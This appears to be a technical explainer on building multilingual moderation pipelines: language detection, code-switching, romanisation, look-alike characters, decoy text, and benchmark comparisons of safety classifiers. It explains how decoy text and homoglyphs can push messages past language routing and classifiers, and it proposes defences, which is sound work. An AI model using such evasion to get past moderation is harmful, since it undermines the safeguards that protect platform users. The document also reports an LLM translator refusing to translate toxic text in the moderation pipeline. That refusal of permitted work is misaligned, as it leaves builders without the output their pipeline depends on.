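When a message's language is uncertain, a fallback can send the original text to a classifier that covers many languages, along with translations made under each plausible language label. It would hold the message only if one of these checks found a possible problem, because uncertainty about the language is not evidence of harm.

Suppose 1,000 messages reach the fallback and 10 are harmful. Blocking everything stops all 10, but also blocks 990 harmless messages. If additional checks catch 70% of the harmful messages and flag 5% of the harmless ones, they stop seven and hold about 50 harmless messages. Three harmful messages get through, but so do about 940 harmless ones that would otherwise have been blocked.

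There are good arguments for more caution in some settings. The additional checks may be weakest in the languages whose messages reach the fallback most often, and the three missed messages may go to other speakers of those languages. Adversaries could also deliberately send messages to the fallback, which would raise the share of harmful messages there. For the most serious risks, a builder might hold any message that the additional checks cannot interpret, while letting ordinary posts through.

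Human review has limits too. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. In the Tamil study, moderators had to judge English machine translations without knowing the original language, so they would have had little chance of noticing a translation from the wrong language. Reviewers on a fallback route should see the original text, the possible languages and each translation.

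Users also need to know why the system acted. Chamisa, who builds moderation technology, describes a Kenyan TikTok creator who posts mostly about politics in Swahili and whose account disappeared in February 2025. The creator got the account back on appeal but never learned the reason for either decision. Nothing in Chamisa's description shows that language detection was responsible. Chamisa argues that a platform can't give the meaningful explanation that the EU's Digital Services Act requires if its system can't identify the language of a post. That may be too strong, because a multilingual classifier could identify a violation without a language label. But a platform can at least tell the user when uncertainty about the language caused a delay.

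Elswah and colleagues recommend telling users whether an automated tool was trained on the language of their post. A platform could also let users name the language when they appeal. Since the user controls that answer, the pipeline should add the named language to the list of possible languages without removing the others.

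## Handling mixed scripts, mixed languages and decoy text

Adding a language to the list of candidates helps when a message could be in either of two languages, but it helps less when the message contains both, because any single label is then incomplete. Messages can also mix scripts (writing systems), such as the Latin alphabet, Cyrillic and Devanagari, which is used to write Hindi.

### Four kinds of text that cause similar errors

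| Kind of text | Harmless example | Why the label may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code-switching | "See you at the library after lunch, trae el libro" ("bring the book") | The message is in two languages, but the detector returns one. |
| Romanised text | "Yah pani hai" ("This is water" in Hindi) | The detector may know Hindi only in Devanagari. |
| Visually similar characters | "vaso" typed with a Cyrillic "а" | The word looks Spanish, but one of its letters isn't in the Spanish alphabet. |
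| Decoy text | "El vaso está en la oficina", followed by an unrelated English paragraph about the weather | The English outweighs the Spanish. |

Large platforms constantly receive code-switched text. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) cites an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets switch languages. Usually one language provides the grammar and the other provides words or phrases. For example, a Turkish speaker might write "yarın bir status yapıp işlerin üstünden geçelim", roughly "let's do a status tomorrow and go over the work", where "status" is the only English word.

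Romanised text is written in Latin letters but in a language that normally uses another script. It is common in text messages and on social media. The 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution all officially use other scripts, but people often type them in Latin letters. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) cites a 2017 industry report to estimate that detection of such text affects more than 735 million internet users.

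Romanisation, like code-switching, is not evidence of harm. A system that treated it as suspicious would scrutinise a Hindi speaker's messages more closely because of their keyboard.

Visually similar characters are a different problem because the reader may not know they are there. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are separate characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, but paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* describes them as visually identical. Replacing the Latin "a" in "vaso" with the Cyrillic one changes both of the word's trigrams, so a detector loses most of its evidence for Spanish. This can also happen by accident, for example when someone copies text from a badly scanned document.

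Mixed scripts alone don't show that anything is wrong. Ordinary Japanese combines Chinese characters with two Japanese scripts, and software that checks for mixed scripts, such as Docs.rs' *unicode-security 0.1.2*, has a combined category for Japanese and another for Korean.

Decoy text is the only one of the four that is deliberate by definition, but ordinary messages can look the same. Examples include a short Spanish comment on a long English quotation and an office worker's email that ends in an English legal notice. A filter that searched for decoy text would flag these messages too. Labeling each part of a message separately is safer, because the added text then doesn't affect the label on the rest.

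### Why one label is not enough

A fastText-style detector averages its word vectors, so a language's raw score for a message is the average of its scores for the words. Suppose a message has *n* English words, which favour English over Spanish by *a* points on average, and *m* Spanish words, which favour Spanish by *b* points. The overall advantage for English is:

*D* = (*na* − *mb*) / (*n* + *m*)

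If the evidence is equally strong in both languages, the detector picks the language of the longer part. "See you at the library after lunch, trae el libro" has 7 English words (*n*) and 3 Spanish words (*m*). With an illustrative advantage of 6 points for both *a* and *b*, *D* is 2.4. If English and Spanish are the only candidates, softmax turns this into a probability of about 92% for English. The router then skips translation, and the moderation classifier receives "trae el libro" in Spanish.

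The average doesn't show that three of the words strongly favoured Spanish, because an all-English message with weaker evidence in every word could get the same score. Naive Bayes adds the evidence instead of averaging it, so it can assign even higher confidence to the language of the longer part.

Taking the detector's second choice as well often doesn't help, because it may be a language closely related to the first. Kargaran and colleagues cite a Turkish sentence that ends with the English phrase "falling in love at a coffee shop". The detector OpenLID ranked Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian, with English fifteenth. This is one reason detectors rarely named both languages in the mixed sentences that Ojo and colleagues collected.

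Labelling a mixed message as English is the more harmful mistake, as it is with Danish messages, because nobody then translates the non-English part. Builders can reduce the harm by translating any message that plausibly contains another language, even before they adopt a method that labels individual words.

### Detecting romanised text

Romanisation removes the original script, one of the detector's best clues. Hindi and Urdu speakers can largely understand each other, but the languages are easy to tell apart in writing because Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. That difference disappears when both are written in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shared word meaning "complete", which appears in both languages as "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn".

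Madhani and colleagues built IndicLID, a language detector for Indian languages. It was about 98% accurate on text in each language's usual script but only 80% accurate on romanised text. It did worst on inputs of fewer than 10 words, and it often confused closely related languages such as Hindi and Urdu.

A shortage of training data contributes to these errors. Researchers who collect web text usually discard passages that a detector can't label confidently, which removes much of the romanised text. Later detectors train on those collections and have the same weakness.

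Madhani and colleagues filled the gap by using a program to convert text into Latin letters, but it spelled each word the same way every time. When they romanised their test sentences with the same program, IndicLID's accuracy rose to 96%. A developer who tested only on machine-romanised text would therefore greatly overestimate how well a detector handles text from real users.

#### Training on varied spellings

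People romanise the same word in different ways, so Benton and colleagues varied the spellings in their artificial training text. For each word, their program produced the eight most likely romanised spellings and chose one at random, with a higher chance for likelier spellings.

In a development test on 11 languages, a fastText detector was 81.3% accurate when trained on one fixed spelling per word and 88.2% accurate when trained on varied spellings from the same romanisation model. On the full test of 20 languages, the best detector trained only on artificial text had an F1 score of 85.4, compared with 74.7 for IndicLID. Adding romanised text from the web to the training data raised that score to 88.2.

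The new detector is also fast enough for live moderation, because it is a simple fastText model. IndicLID sends difficult sentences to a larger neural network, so it handled only 10 sentences per second in its developers' test. The developers' fastText model handled about 37,000 per second but was less accurate.

The improvement was largest for the languages that detectors confused most. On the development sentences, the best artificial training data raised the F1 score for Hindi from 65.5 to 83.4. The score for Tamil, already 93.8, rose by less than a point. The score for Urdu rose from 56.3 to 74.3, but the improved detector still recognised only 65% of Urdu sentences.

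These results are weak evidence about skipped translation, because the romanised test contained no English sentences. Most of the sentences also came from Wikipedia, and volunteers or annotators had retyped them in Latin letters. Chat messages are shorter and often contain English words, so anyone building a moderation system would need to test separately how often a detector mistakes romanised Hindi for English.

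#### Using the script as well as the language

A correct label of "Hindi" may still lead to the wrong route. A translator trained on Hindi in Devanagari may do badly on romanised Hindi such as "Yah pani hai". Some detectors avoid this ambiguity by including the script in the label, such as "hin_Latn" for Hindi in Latin letters. The router can then choose a translator that accepts romanised Hindi, or convert the message to Devanagari first. Conversion can introduce errors, because one romanised spelling may match several Hindi words.

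*GlotScript* (2023) presents a separate tool that reports how much of a text is in each of 161 scripts. It could tell a Russian phrase in Cyrillic from an English one, but it can't tell English from Spanish or romanised Hindi, since all three use Latin letters.

*GlotScript* also lists the known writing systems of more than 7,000 languages. A pipeline could use such a list to flag a label when the language isn't normally written in the message's script. But it should not reject the label automatically, because romanised text may be correctly labelled.

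### Finding languages word by word

When a message mixes languages within one script, the pipeline has to examine smaller pieces of text to identify them. Developers can train a detector for a particular pair of languages, but a platform may receive hundreds of combinations. Two more general methods reuse an ordinary detector's scores for individual words.

#### MaskLID

MaskLID finds a message's main language, hides the words that fit it and then examines what remains. It needs no training beyond the detector's own. With the settings that Kargaran and colleagues used, it works as follows:

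1. The detector labels the whole message, for example as Turkish.
2. The method ranks the possible languages for each word. If Turkish is among the top three, it marks the word for masking, meaning removal from the next round.
3. It checks the label by collecting every word that has Turkish among its top 15 languages. The detector must give Turkish a probability of at least 90% on those words alone. If it doesn't, the method relaxes its limits and tries again.
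4. It masks the marked words. If the remaining text is longer than 20 bytes, the detector labels that text, and the process repeats for up to two languages in total.

Masking every word that has Turkish among its top three predicted languages also removes words that look slightly more like Azerbaijani but probably belong to the Turkish part. In the coffee-shop sentence, this left "film" and "falling in love at a coffee shop", which OpenLID labelled English with a probability of 0.9999.

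The table shows how many sentences GlotLID labelled with exactly the right two languages, with and without MaskLID.

| Languages | Sentences | GlotLID alone | GlotLID with MaskLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish and English | 333 | 4 | 91 |
| Basque and Spanish | 440 | 9 | 43 |
| Hindi and English | 253 | 5 | 29 |
| Nepali and English | 712 | 0 | 22 |

MaskLID found about ten times as many language pairs, but still in only 185 of 1,738 sentences, or 11%. The test also excluded mixed sentences of 40 bytes or fewer, which would probably have been harder.

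Most of the missed Turkish-English sentences contained too little English. The English part averaged about 18 bytes in sentences that GlotLID with MaskLID labelled only Turkish, and 42 bytes in those it labelled correctly. The minimum length is meant to prevent errors on words like "status". Given that word alone, OpenLID labelled it Norwegian Nynorsk and GlotLID labelled it Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda.

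Lowering the minimum text length detects more mixed-language messages but also labels more messages with languages they don't contain. With a 20-byte minimum, GlotLID combined with MaskLID assigned an extra language to 31 of 508 English sentences, compared with 4 for GlotLID alone. Raising the minimum to 25 bytes reduced these errors, but it also reduced the number of correctly labelled mixed Turkish-English sentences from 91 to 67.

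A limit in bytes also allows fewer characters in some scripts than in others. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text online, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. Twenty bytes therefore hold 20 English letters but only six Devanagari characters. A builder who adapts the method to several scripts should count characters instead and test the limit in each script.

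Exact-match scoring doesn't fully suit moderation systems because it counts a missed English word in a Turkish sentence and a missed Turkish word in an English sentence as equal errors. Only the second error sends the classifier a word it may not understand.

#### Choosing all the labels together

Radoła and colleagues found two weaknesses in MaskLID. It relies on word scores that are often wrong, and it can't correct an early mistake because it chooses the first language before searching for a second. To address the first, they used their detector trained on single words as well as sentences. To address the second, they developed a method based on integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of whole-number choices under a set of rules. Here each choice is 1 if a word belongs to a language and 0 if it doesn't.

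The version that worked best overall has four steps:

1. The detector scores each word in every language.
2. The program looks for the assignment of words to languages with the highest total score. A word can have at most one language, and a sentence at most two.
3. The second language's word scores count for only 75% of their value, and each language in the answer incurs a fixed penalty. A second language therefore needs substantial evidence.
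4. If the main language is among a word's ten most likely languages, the word must go to the main language. Each language must also account for at least five characters.

The program maximises:

*O* = (*S₁* + 0.75*S₂*) / *T* − *PL*

*S₁* and *S₂* are the total scores of the words assigned to the main and second languages. *T* is the number of words in the sentence, *P* is the penalty and *L* is the number of languages in the answer.

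The table gives invented scores for "Nos vemos at the library" ("See you at the library"). To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses a penalty of 2 and leaves out the rules in step 4.

| Word | Spanish score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| Nos | 8 | 1 |
| vemos | 9 | 0 |
| at | 2 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 9 |
| library | 0 | 9 |

Assigning every word to English gives 25/5 − 2 = 3. Assigning the last three words to English and the first two to Spanish gives (24 + 0.75 × 17)/5 − 4 = 3.35. The second score is higher, so the program chooses both languages.

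In "This café is nice", the second language would add much less. Suppose the four words score 9, 5, 8 and 8 in English, and "café" scores 7 in French. English alone gives 30/4 − 2 = 5.5, while English and French together give (25 + 0.75 × 7)/4 − 4, or about 3.6. The program correctly treats the sentence as English even though "café" scores higher in French.

The penalty and extra rules are necessary because a simpler version detected two languages in almost every sentence. It labelled 67% of mixed sentences correctly but only 4% of single-language sentences. In one development example, it labelled part of an English sentence about swimming as Papiamento, a Caribbean language.

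#### Results and limits

The test contained about 24,500 mixed sentences in eight language pairs, from social media and conversation transcripts. It also included single-language sentences in each of the ten languages. The table gives the share of sentences labelled with exactly the right language or languages, with each language or pair weighted equally.

| Method | Mixed sentences | One-language sentences | Average |
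|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 29% | 80% | 54% |
| New detector with MaskLID | 39% | 94% | 67% |
| New detector with integer linear programming | 54% | 88% | 71% |

Most of the improvement in the average came from better word scores. Integer linear programming added 15 percentage points on mixed sentences but lost 6 on sentences in one language. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends partly on how common code-switching is. On a platform where only 5% of messages mix languages, the new detector with MaskLID would label about 91% of all messages correctly, compared with 86% for integer linear programming. A builder might still prefer integer linear programming if missing a language does more harm than wrongly adding one.

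Performance varied greatly by language pair. With both improvements, the share of Turkish-English sentences labelled correctly rose from 34% to 78%, but the share for Hindi-English sentences rose from 10% to only 34%. Some of the social media text was too short or unclear to label reliably.

Integer linear programming also left only 3% of words in the test without a language, compared with 23% for MaskLID with the new detector. The pipeline uses each word's language to select what to translate. In a sentence mixing French and Wolof, a language of West Africa, MaskLID wrongly labelled "vraiment" ("really") and a misspelled French word for "pressure" as Wolof. Too little French then remained for MaskLID to identify it as the second language, while integer linear programming identified both languages.

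The tests allowed at most two languages and used only Latin letters. A program romanised the monolingual Hindi and Nepali sentences, which probably made their spelling more regular than a person's would be. The method also can't split a word like "switché", which combines an English verb with a French ending.

Speed is another obstacle. On a desktop computer, the best overall version took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences. At that speed, a platform receiving 116 one-sentence messages per second would need about 36 such computers. Limiting the number of candidate languages would shorten the running time. Using the method only when an ordinary detector reports low confidence would save more time, but it would miss mixed messages that the detector mislabels with high confidence.

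### A defence in five steps

A moderation pipeline can combine these methods in the following order:

1. Keep the original message and make a normalised copy, meaning one that represents equivalent characters in the same way.
2. Split the message where the script or language seems to change, using sentence and paragraph boundaries where possible.
3. Label each part separately, allowing several possible languages when the part is short.
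4. Translate the non-English parts separately and leave the English parts unchanged.
5. Run the moderation classifier on each part and on the whole message, with the translations in their original positions.

Labelling each part of a message separately largely removes the advantage of decoy text. An English paragraph can still be labelled English, but it no longer determines whether "El vaso está en la oficina" goes to the translator.

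#### Normalising without damaging the text

Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. For example, "ü" may be a single character, or a "u" followed by a separate mark for the two dots. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard forms that give equivalent strings the same representation. Converting text to one of these forms prevents a detector from treating the two versions of "ü" as different evidence.

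A stronger kind of normalisation also replaces characters that differ mainly in style or layout. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020, an earlier version) gives examples such as changing "ℍ" to "H" and a non-breaking space to an ordinary one. It also warns that some of these differences carry meaning in mathematics. This normalisation is therefore useful for the detector's copy of the text, but the result should not replace the original.

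Neither kind of normalisation changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters. Unicode has a separate table for visually similar characters, which paultendo says covers 6,565 of them. Software uses the table to convert two strings into simplified "skeletons", then checks whether the skeletons match. Skeletons are suitable for comparison but not for translation, because converting a whole Russian message would replace many correct Cyrillic letters with Latin ones.

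A moderation pipeline could limit these replacements to words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. If a replacement changes the message's language label, the pipeline can keep the old and new labels as candidates. It should not treat a word as harmful just because it mixes the two scripts.

Deleting all invisible characters before translation would damage ordinary text in Persian and Sinhala. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example in which removing an invisible character between two letters changes the meaning from "a letter" to "names of". In Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, removing a different invisible character makes the country's name look wrong.

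*Unicode Security Mechanisms* advises restricting certain characters in identifiers such as web addresses, where one string has to refer to one thing, but explicitly leaves them available for general text. A platform might reasonably block such characters in usernames, but the same rule would be too strict for messages.

#### Splitting and labelling the parts

Text is easiest to split where the script changes, followed by paragraph and sentence breaks. Within a sentence, the pipeline can look for a run of words in another language. Very small pieces should usually stay in their sentence. For example, removing "status" from the Turkish example would leave a gap in the sentence's grammar and a single word that detectors can't identify reliably.

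Neighbouring text, such as a user's earlier messages, can add candidate languages for a short part but should not rule out any language that the part's own words support. If the part's language is still uncertain, the fallback route can translate it under several language labels.

X-Guard's result on 100 mixed prompts offers limited support for translating each piece of a message separately, but its developers did not compare this with translating the whole message under one language label. A builder should run that comparison on real code-switched messages, since splitting them in the wrong places could cancel out the benefit of more accurate labels.

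### What splitting loses

Translation often depends on the rest of the sentence. In Spanish, "trae el libro" can mean "bring the book" or "he brings the book". If it follows "See you at the library after lunch", it is probably a request. A translator given only the Spanish words may choose the wrong meaning.

Even when each part is translated correctly, its meaning can also depend on the other parts. In "The food here is wonderful. Es broma" ("I'm joking"), the first sentence is praise, but the two together are a complaint. Similarly, one part of an abusive message might name a person while another contains the insult. The classifier could rate each part acceptable and miss the attack.

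Splitting can also create false alarms. Someone may quote an insult in Spanish and explain in English that they are reporting it. A classifier that reads only the quotation cannot distinguish the person reporting the abuse from the person who wrote it.

The check on the whole message should therefore use a version in which English translations replace the non-English parts. This preserves the order of the parts and the connection between them. A second, multilingual classifier could also check the original and may recover meaning lost in translation.

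The whole-message check can't replace the checks on individual parts, because a classifier may give a short harmful sentence too little weight beside several harmless paragraphs, even if every word is in English.

### The false alarms from checking every part

Checking more parts gives the classifier more opportunities to flag a harmless message by mistake. If the false alarm rate for each part is *f* and a message has *k* independent parts, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

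*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With a 1% false alarm rate per part, the results are:

| Parts | Harmless messages flagged if any part counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |

If each of ten parts has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. Parts of a real message are rarely independent, because they often share a subject and style. If the classifier tends to make the same mistake on several parts, the rate for the whole message will be lower. The check on the complete message may also add some false alarms.

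These extra errors would affect bilingual users more if the pipeline split only mixed messages. Under the same assumptions, a harmless message with three parts is about three times as likely to be flagged as one with a single part. A builder should therefore measure the false alarm rate by number of parts as well as by language.

The simplest remedy is to split each message into fewer parts. Neighbouring sentences in the same language can usually stay together, so a message with ten sentences may need only two or three parts. Longer parts also give the detector more evidence. But if the parts are too long, a harmful sentence may again have little effect on the classifier's score.

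A stricter threshold can also reduce false alarms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% across ten independent parts, the rate for each part would have to fall to about 0.1%. The classifier would then miss more harmful parts, especially those with scores near the threshold.

Requiring two flagged parts would reduce the overall false alarm rate to about 0.4%, but it would usually allow one harmful sentence surrounded by harmless text, which is the pattern decoy text creates. Averaging the parts' scores has a similar weakness.

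A better option is to have a flag on one part trigger a second check with the full context. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 956 of 10,000 harmless messages with ten parts each. If the second check clears 90% of those, about 96 remain flagged, or roughly 1% of the harmless messages. The second check will also wrongly clear some harmful messages. If the first check catches 80% of harmful messages and the second clears a tenth of those, the pipeline catches 72%.

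A slower classifier or a human reviewer who understands the languages involved could do the second check. Either should receive the original message, its translations and the part that caused the flag.

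## Deciding whether moderation should depend on a language label

Splitting a message or translating it under several language labels makes a wrong label less harmful, but the labels still determine what the moderation classifier receives. A builder can also make the pipeline depend less on the labels, or stop using them to route messages.

### Four designs

| Design | Misrouting it removes | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
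|---|---|---|---|
| Route by detected language | None | Skipped translation and wrong-source translation | Translating the messages labelled non-English |
| Translate everything without a label | Both kinds, if the translator needs no source language | The translator may copy, refuse or mistranslate the text | Translating every message, including English ones |
| Apply a multilingual classifier to the original | Both kinds | The classifier may be weak in the message's language | A larger or newer classifier, and tests in every language |
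| Check both the original and a translation | A wrong label affects only one of the two checks | Both checks may miss the same message | Two checks per message and more false alarms |

Routing by language minimizes the translation needed to use an English classifier. If 80% of a platform's million daily messages are in English, the platform translates about 200,000 of them. Translating everything would require five times as many translations and delay the English messages too.

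A system can also depend on a language label without seeming to use one. Amazon Translate's "auto" setting, for example, calls a language detector, so a pipeline that sends every message through it still depends on a detected label. An LLM prompted only to "translate into English" needs no label, although it still has to recognise the language from the text.

A multilingual classifier can have the same problem. If harmful messages tend to get lower scores in Thai than in English, a builder may set a lower threshold for Thai, and the pipeline then needs a language label to choose the threshold. A wrong label does less damage here than in a translate-then-moderate pipeline, because the classifier still receives the original text.

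### Translation compared with direct classification

*Translate, then Detect* compares classifying texts directly with translating them first, using texts that people wrote and labelled in 17 languages. Its 27 pipelines combine five translation systems with nine classifiers, including LLMs acting as judges. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a pipeline scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

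For nine of the languages, the table shows the best AUC among classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test ("Matching data") and among those that were not ("Other data"). A builder who downloads a classifier is usually in the "Other data" situation.

| Language | Direct, other data | Direct, matching data | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
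| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The best translation pipeline beat the best classifier trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. Against classifiers trained on matching data, it won in three of seven languages and tied in two when scores were rounded to two decimal places. A builder with good labelled data in a language may therefore gain little from translation.

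Four of translation's 13 wins are weak evidence. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both designs scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked harmless texts above toxic ones more often than the reverse. These four test sets come from the same collection as the Hindi set, on which scores were also below 0.5. A fault such as reversed labels would explain this pattern, and correcting it would turn all four wins into losses. The paper does not discuss this possibility. The better evidence for translation is that it won in nine of the ten languages where both designs beat chance.

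The comparison also uses the best pipeline for each language, chosen from the test results. This favours translation because there were more translated combinations to choose from than direct ones. With one classifier fixed for both designs, translation still performed better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation usually helped more in languages with more web text and better translators. This is a drawback for moderation, because the languages with the least text are the most likely to lack a classifier. Amharic, which has the least web text of the 17 languages, is an exception, with a score of 0.99, high enough to justify checking it on a second Amharic dataset.

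The study did not test a language detector. The researchers knew the language of every dataset and named it in the prompt to the LLM translators ("from Spanish into English", for example). The results therefore show what translation can add when the label is right, but not how much of that advantage remains when a detector makes mistakes or a user causes them.

#### How often the translator refused

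Llama 3.1 8B, one of the LLM translators, sometimes refused to translate toxic text, most often in Thai. The charts of refusal rates have scales that go up to 20% for Thai, 5% for eight languages including Spanish, German and Russian, and 0.3% for eight others including Amharic and Tamil. A builder who tested only in Tamil would see almost no refusals.

A separate model counted the refusals, and people checked a sample of its decisions. In that sample, the model was right every time in Thai and German, but only 75% of the time in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. The true refusal rates in those last three languages may therefore be lower than the charted ones. The 70% figure for Ukrainian comes from the paper's table, but its text describes the Ukrainian result as perfect.

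Further training on translation examples reduced measured refusals in every language, and the retrained model produced valid translations of every text in the human-checked sample. However, AUC improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text. A builder who retrains a translator to stop refusals should also check that moderation has not become worse in smaller languages.

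### How one classifier can cover many languages

A multilingual classifier, like the embedding models that check translations, relies on texts with similar meanings having similar vectors, even in different languages. If it learns from English examples which vectors indicate harm, it can apply some of that knowledge to Spanish text without seeing a language label.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used this similarity to choose training languages for a classifier aimed at 100 languages. They started from XLM-R, an existing model trained on text in 100 languages, and proceeded as follows:

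1. They translated a set of prompts into each language and averaged the vectors that XLM-R produced for them.
2. They put languages with similar averages into the same group, which gave eight groups.
3. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in all.
4. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained the classifier on all 13.

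Training on a related language helped. For a set of Indian and neighbouring languages, a version trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.3, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. For Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi itself (86.1 against 85.6).

OmniGuard, a method from 2025, moderates text using the vectors inside an LLM instead of training a separate language model. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own vectors. OmniGuard picks the layer where the vectors for translations of the same sentence are most similar compared with those for unrelated sentences, then trains a small classifier on that layer's vectors.

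If the vectors come from the chatbot itself, it already calculates them to respond, so moderation adds little delay. The classifier also benefits from the chatbot's language skills, which narrows the gap between the text the chatbot can process and the text the filter can. But the builder needs access to the model's internal vectors, which many commercial services don't provide. The method will also work badly in a language whose vectors aren't aligned with those of the training languages.

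### Results from multilingual classifiers

#### CREST

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on 11 languages that were not among its 13 training languages. The table gives the larger version's average F1 over six tests and its F1 on JBB-Behaviors, one of the six, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language | Average of six tests | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
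| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The averages are remarkably even, but F1 can make a classifier look better than it is when a test contains many harmful texts. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of:

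*F* = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

Here *h* is the share of texts that are harmful. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67. CREST's 68.6 in Thai is barely higher, which suggests that it had trouble distinguishing the two. On a test with only harmful requests, flagging everything would score 100, so a high F1 there is not evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

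The non-English test and training data were also machine-translated. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge both limits and note weaker results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set about local norms. The larger version of CREST scored 56.8 there and the smaller one 69.4.

Another of their tests, IndicSafe, allows a small comparison of direct classification and translation. The larger version of CREST scored 81.8 on the original texts in Indian languages and 84.9 on English translations of them. One version of PolyGuard scored 91.4 on the translations. So even a classifier that supports a language may do better on a translation than on the original.

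#### PolyGuard

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderation model of the same name that covers 17 languages. It was trained on 1.91 million examples, about three-quarters of them machine-translated and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. On harmful requests in the paper's own test, the best version had an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

That test also consists of translations, and its harm labels come from the English originals. Speakers of each language checked a sample of 50 texts from the training and test data. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and their majority verdicts on the originals and the translations nearly always matched. They agreed much less with each other about what was harmful, so some of the labels are open to dispute.

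PolyGuard did worse outside English on all four of the other tests that compared them:

| Test | English F1 | Multilingual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

XSafety was difficult for every system, perhaps partly because of how the researchers labelled it. But the score for Google's moderation service fell only from 50.4 to 41.8, so the size of the drop also depends on the classifier.

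#### The SingGuard comparison

SingGuard is a family of moderation models from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. *SingGuard* (Bai, He et al., 2026) compares these models with other classifiers on PolyGuardPrompts, which is PolyGuard's own test, and on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. The table shows results for user prompts. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

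| Classifier | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | F1, RTP-LX | Unsafe prompts missed, RTP-LX | False alarm rate, RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 71% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 0.55 | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.84 | 0.52 | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.88 | 0.86 | 17% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.80 | 0.88 | 7% | 61% |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 14% | 19% |

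Three of the classifiers drop sharply on RTP-LX. The two Qwen3Guard rows suggest that the cause may be the threshold for calling a text unsafe, rather than a failure to understand the languages. Both rows are the same model, but the strict setting counts texts it considers controversial as unsafe. That change alone cut the share of missed prompts from 65% to 17%. The model had evidently labeled many of the prompts controversial, but the loose setting counted them as safe.

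The strict setting also raised the false alarm rate on RTP-LX from about 3% to 29%. F1 obscures much of this increase because about 75% of the RTP-LX prompts are unsafe. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.86, the same as Qwen3Guard's strict setting. Granite Guardian scored 0.88 while flagging about 61% of the harmless prompts, a rate that would make it unusable on a platform where most messages are harmless.

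These averages combine many languages, so they don't show which languages each classifier handles poorly. Scores also differ between papers. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of about 0.45 on RTP-LX in both the *PolyGuard* and *SingGuard* results, but 0.64 in the next study. A builder should compare classifiers within one study or, preferably, on the platform's own messages.

#### BabelGuard

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract rules from AI regulations and policy documents, then to write test messages directly in the target language instead of machine-translating them. The test, called BabelSafe, covers 13 language settings, counting French and Canadian French separately. Their classifier, BabelGuard, comes in a small version that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and a larger one that can check a message against a supplied rule.

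Most existing classifiers did much worse on BabelSafe than on PolyGuardPrompts. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.71 on BabelSafe's simple requests and to 0.34 on its harder ones with more context. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and 0.06, respectively. The larger BabelGuard scored 0.97 and 0.90, but had a false alarm rate of 19% on the harder requests.

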